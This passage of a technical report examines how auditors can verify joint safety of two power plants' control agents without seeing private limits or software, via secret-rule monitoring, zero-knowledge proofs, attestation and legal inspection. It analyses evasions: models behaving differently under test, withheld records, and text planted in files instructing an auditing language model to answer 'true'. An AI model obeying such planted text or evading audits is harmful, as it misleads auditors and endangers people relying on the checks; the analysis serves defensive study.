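With g = 2, t = 3 and α = 5, both sides of this equation are 16 modulo 23. The system can't distinguish the labels g and g^t from unrelated random numbers, so it can't work out the wiring and learns only the size of the circuit.

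After the initial setup, the system sends a single message per round. At a standard security level, rules with roughly 90 to 150 gates took 0.23 to 0.30 seconds per round. A rule about staff entering and leaving an office, with 7,127 gates, took 19 seconds, and one about locks in a computer program, with 5,700 gates, took 20 seconds. B's rule is only a small sum and a comparison, so it would probably be among the fast ones.

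*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by dividing the monitor among several computers. The system splits each output into secret shares, one per computer, and the computers evaluate the rule on the shares. A round took 0.07 to 0.18 seconds for the office rule, even with 1,000 doors, and 0.16 to 1.3 seconds for the lock rule.

The system still doesn't learn the rule, but every computer in the monitor does. The experiments used three computers and assumed that no two would pool their data. As with Meel and Ulukus's protocol, it is hard to say who should own the computers. B could read A's draws if it owned all three, and if outside companies owned them, each company would learn B's limit.

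*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) checks a finished recording against a secret rule. Its protocol reveals to both sides the margin by which the recording meets or breaks the rule, which helps testers search for faults. This margin is much like slack, so it would expose the plants' limits just as DePAint's slack reports do. For recordings with 250 measurements, the main calculation took 0.13 to 1.59 seconds, after preparation that produced about 4.2 gigabytes of data.

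*Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) hides a system's data with noise instead of encryption. This may suit hospital statistics, but the noise could hide a one-unit overload of B's cable or cause a false alarm.

### One plant's policy and the other's limit

None of these methods checks A's whole secret policy against B's secret limit.

| Method | Is A's software secret? | Is B's limit secret? | What the check covers |
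|---|---|---|---|
| Berrang and colleagues | Yes | No | Every run of the committed program |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, except the network's layout | No | Every input in a chosen range |
| Henzinger and colleagues, secret rule | Yes | Yes | The current run, step by step |
| Karimi and colleagues | Yes | From A, but not from the monitor's computers | The current run, step by step |
| Koll and colleagues | Yes | Yes, apart from what the margin reveals | One finished recording |

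Henzinger and colleagues' protocol for secret rules fits best if the plants only need to check each step. B would tell A its planned draw, A would enter both draws, and B would learn whether they would overload the cable. If the plants did this before drawing any power, B could prevent an overload. As with any series of yes-or-no answers, though, A could still work out the limit.

B could abuse the protocol too, because A can't see the rule and so can't tell whether it concerns the cable. For example, B could choose a rule that outputs a different binary digit of A's draw in each round. A should therefore enter only data it is willing to reveal. The protocol also assumes both sides are honest but curious, so it doesn't stop A from entering a false draw.

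Each plant could prove something about its own policy to cover every future step, but two separate proofs can fail in the same way as circular promises. Suppose A proves that its policy never overloads the transformer as long as B draws at most 2, and B proves that its policy never overloads the cable as long as A draws at most 2. If A draws 4 and B draws 3, both proofs are still valid but both limits are broken, because neither plant has proved what the other assumed.

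The proofs need a shared interface, such as a contract with public caps of 4 and 2. Each plant can then prove in zero knowledge that its software stays within its own cap. It can also commit to its limit and prove that (4, 2) satisfies that limit. These four proofs establish joint safety as long as the committed software runs and the committed limits are the real ones. As before, the caps rule out some safe joint actions and reveal something about the limits.

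Instead of fixed caps, the plants could use commitments to their draws as the interface. At each step, A commits to its draw of 4 and B to its draw of 2, and multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to 6. A divides the commitment to its limit by this product to get a commitment to its slack, then proves that the slack isn't negative. It needs a range proof because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 11, for example, a slack of −1 looks the same as 10.

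B does the same for its cable, but squares the commitment to its own draw because that draw counts double. Both proofs refer to the same two draws at the same step. To write these proofs, the plants have to tell each other their draws and the random numbers behind the commitments. An outsider sees neither the draws nor the limits, but does see that B's draw counts double unless B adds a further proof to hide this.

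### When an agent goes on learning

A proof about a committed policy covers only that policy. If A keeps training its network, the new weights no longer match the commitment, and the old proof does not cover the new network's behavior.

A little retraining can make a safe policy unsafe. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) trained agents to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained them with the holes in different places. Before retraining, the agents crossed the original lake safely every time. Afterwards, they crossed it safely only 10% of the time, although they still chose a safe action in 88% of the places where a wrong move was dangerous. A standard technique that discourages changes to important weights raised the share of safe crossings to only 60%.

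A could write a new proof after every update, but training often involves thousands of updates, and each proof could take minutes. A proof that the training was done correctly shows that the new weights came from the declared procedure and data (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*), but that procedure could still produce an unsafe policy.

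Another option is to prove in advance that a whole range of policies is safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) developed this approach for machine-learning models in general, and Anisimov and colleagues apply it to agents. They start from a safe policy and find a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within these ranges gives a safe policy. After each training step, they move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

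To prove that all these policies are safe, they calculate bounds on the probability that any of the policies could give each action. Suppose three of four actions are safe in some state, and every policy in the range gives these three a combined probability above 3/4. Under each policy, at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/4, so the most likely action is safe.

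With this method, the agents still crossed the original lake safely in every episode after retraining, and they always reached the goal on the new lake. On larger lakes they stayed safe but did slightly worse on the new task. The range may contain no policy that performs well, so safety can limit what an agent can learn. The guarantee also requires a finite number of states, a known list of unsafe actions, and an agent that always takes its most likely action. An agent that chose actions at random according to its probabilities could still fall into a hole.

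Plant A could in principle combine this method with zero-knowledge proofs. It would prove once that every policy in the range keeps the plant's draw at or below 4. After each update, it would commit to the new weights and prove only that they lie within the range, which should take much less computation than a new safety proof.

A runtime monitor doesn't need a new proof after a policy update, because it checks the draws rather than the policy's weights. But it can't show in advance that the updated policy will behave safely.

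B may also keep learning. A's proof remains valid if it relies only on B's public cap of 2 and B stays within that cap. If A proved its policy safe only against the policy B was using at the time, the proof could stop applying after B's next update.

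## What assurance can an outside auditor obtain?

A safety inspector, an insurer or the hospital that depends on B's cable may want to know whether the two plants are safe together, but neither plant will show an outsider its limit or control software. For the answer to be yes, the plants must have recorded every constraint that matters, the recorded constraints must be genuine, and the plants' joint behaviour must satisfy them all.

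Any of these conditions can fail by itself. B could leave its cable off the record or record too high a limit, and even if both plants keep honest records, A could draw more than they agreed.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it relies on | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail records | An upper bound on how often the agents break a recorded constraint | Complete, truthful records of independent runs under realistic conditions | One verdict per run |
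| Attested execution | Which program ran in a protected area, and what it produced | Secure hardware and correct input | The program's identity and its output |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a committed number, program or model has a stated property | Sound cryptography, true commitments, and agents that run what they committed to | The statement, the commitments and the proof |
| Runtime monitoring | Whether the current run has broken a rule so far | Truthful measurements from every agent | One verdict per step, and more in some designs |
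| Confidential inspection backed by law | Whether equipment, documents and software match the record | Legal access, skilled staff and discretion | Potentially everything |

Only inspection gives the auditor a direct way to look for missing constraints, and it also discloses the most.

### Counting violations

The cheapest evidence is a record of past runs. The plants mark a run as a pass if they stayed within both limits throughout, and otherwise as a fail. Let p be the probability of a violation in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence rules out every p for which this probability is below 5%, so the upper bound on p solves

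(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 3,000 runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. For large n, the bound after n clean runs is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 clean runs. A single violation in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to 0.16%.

If each run lasts a day, 3,000 runs take more than eight years, and the bound still allows an overload about once every 1,000 days. No number of clean runs reduces the bound to zero, so records alone can't establish that a peak constraint always holds.

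The bound is weaker if the auditor has to combine separate records. If each of 20 agents has a 0.1% bound on the probability of violating its own constraint in a given run, the probability that at least one constraint fails is at most the sum, 2%. This holds even if the violations aren't independent, because any overlap only lowers the probability that at least one occurs.

However, 95% confidence in each agent's bound does not give 95% confidence in the total. A 95% procedure can give a wrong bound 5% of the time, so with 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. To be 95% confident in the 2% total, the auditor needs 99.75% confidence in each agent's bound, which takes about 6,000 clean runs per agent instead of 3,000.

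Recording one verdict for the whole group is better. If all 20 agents take part in the same 3,000 runs and none reports a violation, the bound of 0.1% applies directly to the group. The agents could calculate the verdict with the secret-shared objection check described earlier, so a failed run wouldn't reveal whose constraint it broke.

All these figures are valid only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. If the plants complete 100 runs a day and whether the cable overheats depends on the weather, 3,000 runs may contain little more information than 30 separate days. The bound would then be 9.5%. If none of those days was hot, the record provides no evidence about heatwaves. Agents that keep learning cause a similar problem, because most of the runs come from policies they no longer use. The bound also fails if the plants choose which runs to submit.

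### Fresh test cases

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that models with a valid cryptographic certificate can do far worse on fresh data than they did in the audit. Their remedy depends on the order of events:

1. The model's provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws new test cases at random.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on those cases.

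The provider can't fit the model to cases it hasn't seen, and the commitment prevents it from switching models afterwards. The auditor needs new cases for every audit, since the provider learns the old ones.

Luck and colleagues also work out how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t. It tests n cases and accepts the model if the measured rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. A model whose true rate is t or lower then fails with a probability of at most

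2e^(−2nδ²)

The same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true rate above t + 2δ passes. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is about 0.07%. Halving the margin at the same bound requires four times as many cases.

This test suits error rates of a few percent better than rare accidents. To exclude a violation rate above 0.1% with 99.9% confidence, the auditor needs about 15 million cases under the formula. If the auditor accepts only systems with no violations, about 6,900 cases give the same confidence. But this stricter rule rejects many good systems, since plants that break a limit in one case out of 10,000 would fail about half the time.

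The two plants would commit to their control software before the auditor drew scenarios for demand, weather and prices. The auditor would have to test the two programs together, because testing A's software against a stand-in for B shows little about how A behaves with the real B. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions the auditor draws from. An auditor who can't see B's constraint may not know that the cable weakens above 35 degrees, and so may include too few hot days.

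Luck and colleagues explain that their remedy, fresh data, doesn't work for proofs that a provider trained a model with differential privacy, because the provider chooses the training data and the auditor can't replace it.

### From the committed program to the running one

Even a perfect test covers only the committed program. A company could commit to the audited model and run a different one, a problem that Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call the deployment integrity gap in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently under test conditions than on the road.

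They suggest closing the gap with attestation of the running program, signed logs of which model the company loads, or a hash chain of every input and output. Each entry in a hash chain includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry requires changing every later one.

The agents could also prove every decision as they make it, but this is slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a very small model that normally produces a result in 4.7 microseconds. Proving one result took about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long, and checking the proof took about 0.14 seconds. Protected hardware adds much less delay, with published slowdowns of 1.05 to 2.13 times, but a flaw in the processor can undermine both secrecy and correctness.

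A faster option is to prove a random sample of decisions and link the rest in a hash chain. With one proof per 1,000 decisions, the average time fell to about 1.5 milliseconds per decision. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for occasional audits of single decisions, sampling for continuous streams, and protected hardware where the auditor is willing to trust it.

Sampling detects violations of a peak constraint too slowly. If the plants overload B's cable in 1% of steps and the auditor checks one step in 1,000, the first detection takes 100,000 steps on average, and by then the cable would have been overloaded about 1,000 times.

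An operator can also hide violations by withholding records. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how to attach evidence to an agent's outputs so that others can check that the declared agent produced them, even if a dishonest company runs the computer. For calls to online services, the evidence can be a notarised record of the encrypted exchange. A call notarised this way typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. But the method guarantees nothing about outputs that the company suppresses or delays. Plant A's operator could withhold the records of every overload, and the remaining records would still be authentic.

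The auditor can require consecutive step numbers and count each missing record as a violation. Three gaps among 3,000 otherwise clean and independent records would raise the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.1% to about 0.26%. The plants then gain nothing by withholding a bad record, but messages lost by accident also count as violations.

### Auditing messages without reading them

In *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, Jing and Qi (2025) designed a system that lets a third-party auditor check how agents communicate over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools and other services. The agents communicate as usual and keep copies of their messages. Afterward, an agent sends the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that every message has the required format, that the messages include a stated number of each type, and that they match a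 published list of hashes.

Suppose the two plants used this system for the eight-message search described earlier. The auditor would learn that they exchanged three proposals, two answers, one refusal and two reports of a dead end. It wouldn't learn that they had settled on (4, 2), or whether (4, 2) was safe.

Jing and Qi tested eight-message conversations with three language models. They report that the audit added less than 4.14% to communication overhead, largely because the agents create their proofs after the conversation ends. Messages were limited to 64 bytes, which is shorter than most sentences. They also propose proofs of how much text a model processed and of whether its output is authentic, but the circuit they describe proves neither.

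The hashes may reveal more than Jing and Qi intend. They argue that nobody can recover a message from its hash, which is true of long, unpredictable messages. But their circuit hashes only the message and its length, without the random number that a commitment would include. If B's last message names a draw from 0 to 6 in a known format, the auditor can hash all seven possibilities and see which one matches.

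The proof also covers only the messages that an agent enters. An auditor could compare both plants' lists of hashes and notice a message that only one plant left out, but couldn't detect a side agreement that both omitted.

### True proofs about false values

A zero-knowledge proof about a committed number doesn't show that the number is true. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) examines this source-integrity gap in a system for financial agents. In its main example, an agent proves that a client's order is under a $10 million cap without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million. If the order is really for $12.5 million but the agent commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and is only 608 bytes long, so speed and size are not the main obstacle.

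Gopalakrishna's solution is to have an attested program read the number from the original records. The attestation and the proof must belong together, or a cheat could combine a genuine attestation with a proof about some other number. The system therefore links them in both directions:

1. The company's gateway, a small program that checks proofs, issues a random number for the request.
2. The attested program reads the value and commits to it. Its attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the random number and the action that needs approval.
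3. The program includes a hash of the attestation in the calculation of the proof.
4. The gateway checks both, and also checks that the program is the one the company has approved for this rule.

Replacing either the attestation or the proof breaks the link. But Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone can derive, so the tests show that the steps work together but not that they are secure on real hardware. Every update to the program changes its fingerprint, so the company has to approve it again.

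Even if the hardware is genuine, somebody could feed the attested program a false number, so the program needs an encrypted connection to the original records that ends inside the protected area. The records themselves may also be wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted computing can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

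The two plants' proof of non-negative slack depends on three committed numbers (the two draws and a limit), any of which could be false. Suppose an attested program reads a limit of 8 from the manufacturer's database, but B's cable has aged and can now carry only 7. The proof for (4, 2) would still be valid, but the cable would be 1 unit over its real limit, even though neither plant had lied.

### Questions about private documents

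An auditor who doubts B's limit could ask whether the maintenance log and the latest inspection report support it. Such questions are hard to turn into equations for a zero-knowledge proof, but a language model can read the documents. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system from April 2026 that lets an outsider question such a model without seeing the documents:

1. The owner calculates a hash of every file and signs the list, so it can't change a file during the audit without the model noticing.
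2. An agent based on a language model, which both sides can check through attestation, searches and reads the files from inside a protected area of a processor.
3. The outsider's own agent breaks a broad question into simple ones.
4. The agent in the protected area answers each one with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else.
5. The owner and the protected agent both sign a hash chain of the files it requested and what it received.

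The owner also limits the number of questions. Each answer is one of four possibilities, so it reveals at most 2 bits. With a limit of 40 questions, a session reveals at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a company's software or a 256-bit encryption key.

B's limit is much easier to extract because no joint action puts more than 18 units on the cable, so a binary search needs at most five questions. A question budget that protects a large secret doesn't protect one this small. Rowstron mentions that the owner could approve each question in advance. B could then allow "Does the latest inspection report support the limit in the control software?" and refuse "Is the limit above 9?"

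Rowstron tested the system on 21 published codebases, treating the code as private, and asked five broad questions about each. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and required 23 to 54 simple questions. Seven audits needed more than 40, so they would not have fit in one session with the suggested budget.

The system was good at spotting large mismatches. When Rowstron gave it each piece of code with its own research paper, it found that the code implemented the paper in 18 of 21 cases, partly did so in two and didn't in one. When Rowstron swapped in a randomly chosen wrong paper, it rejected all 21 pairings.

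The system was less reliable on questions of judgement. Three of the five broad questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Switching the paper shouldn't have affected these answers, yet 18 of 63 (29%) changed, including eight of the 21 about cryptography. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% covers all five questions. The system also judged one codebase complete, although a coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons.

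These tests show what such a model can judge, but they don't measure how well the system keeps secrets. Rowstron emulated the protected hardware because the computer had none that was suitable. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on its provider's servers, which received whatever the agent sent from the files. Rowstron expects providers to offer models inside protected hardware in future.

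A dishonest owner could also plant text in a file that instructs the model to answer "true". Rowstron concedes that the system can't reliably prevent this and relies on the signed record to deter it, because the planted text remains in files whose hashes the owner has signed. But the full transcript is encrypted so that only the owner can read it, so an auditor who suspects cheating may need a court to force the owner to decrypt it.

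### Inspection backed by law

A public authority with the right powers can demand documents, examine equipment and punish false answers. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, when it became able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could also require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

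The Commission has begun to use these powers. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But legal access is of limited use without inspectors. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

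These powers concern models, not their users' private constraints. If both plants' agents ran on the same general-purpose model, the Commission could test whether the model tends to keep agreements or make up limits. But it couldn't learn from those tests that B's cable carries 8 units. An electrical inspector would need a separate legal right to enter plant B to find that out.

Inspection can reveal much less if the inspector combines it with cryptography. The inspector could test B's cable once, confirm that it carries 8 units and sign B's commitment to that number. B could use the signed commitment in every later proof, and other auditors would know that a qualified person had checked the limit, but not what the limit was. Each plant would have to trust the inspector with one number, whereas it would have to trust a mediator with every joint action. The signature should expire, because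 the cable may carry less as it ages.

The inspector could do the same for A's transformer and the meters that measure both draws. The proofs would then rest on inspected equipment instead of the plants' own claims, as long as nobody tampered with the equipment after the inspection.

### Missing constraints and agents outside the audit

Even if every recorded limit is genuine, one may be missing from the record. Suppose both plants release warm water into a river, and a fish farm downstream can tolerate the heat from at most 5 units of power. At (4, 2) the plants draw 6, which is too much for the farm, but they satisfy both recorded constraints, their proofs are valid, and their 3,000 runs all count as passes. The farm's private constraint on the joint action is missing because nobody asked the farm to take part.

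An auditor can't find an unrecorded constraint by gathering more evidence about the recorded ones. It has to look for harm outside the record, for example by investigating unexplained damage or asking neighbours what they depend on. It could also publish a list of the participants and invite anyone their actions affect to register a commitment to a constraint of their own. Publishing the list would conflict with agent privacy if the participants want to hide that they are working together. Open registration would also let a competitor restrict the plants by registering a false limit, unless an inspector checked every limit.

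An audit can also leave out an agent because nobody knows it is acting. Suppose plant C secretly connects to A's transformer and draws 1 unit. A and B still draw 4 and 2 units and can prove it, but the transformer now carries 7 units and exceeds its limit. A proof that adds up only the two committed draws can't detect the extra unit.

An auditor could compare the committed draws with the reading of an independent meter on the transformer. If the meter read 7 units while the committed draws added up to 6, the auditor would know that someone else was drawing power or that one of the commitments was false. To avoid revealing the total, the meter could commit to its reading, and the plants could prove whether it matched the sum of their draws. A mismatch would not reveal who caused it or what that agent's limits were. The method also requires a quantity that can be measured in one place, which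 an auditor may not have if the agents affect each other through prices, messages or shared data.
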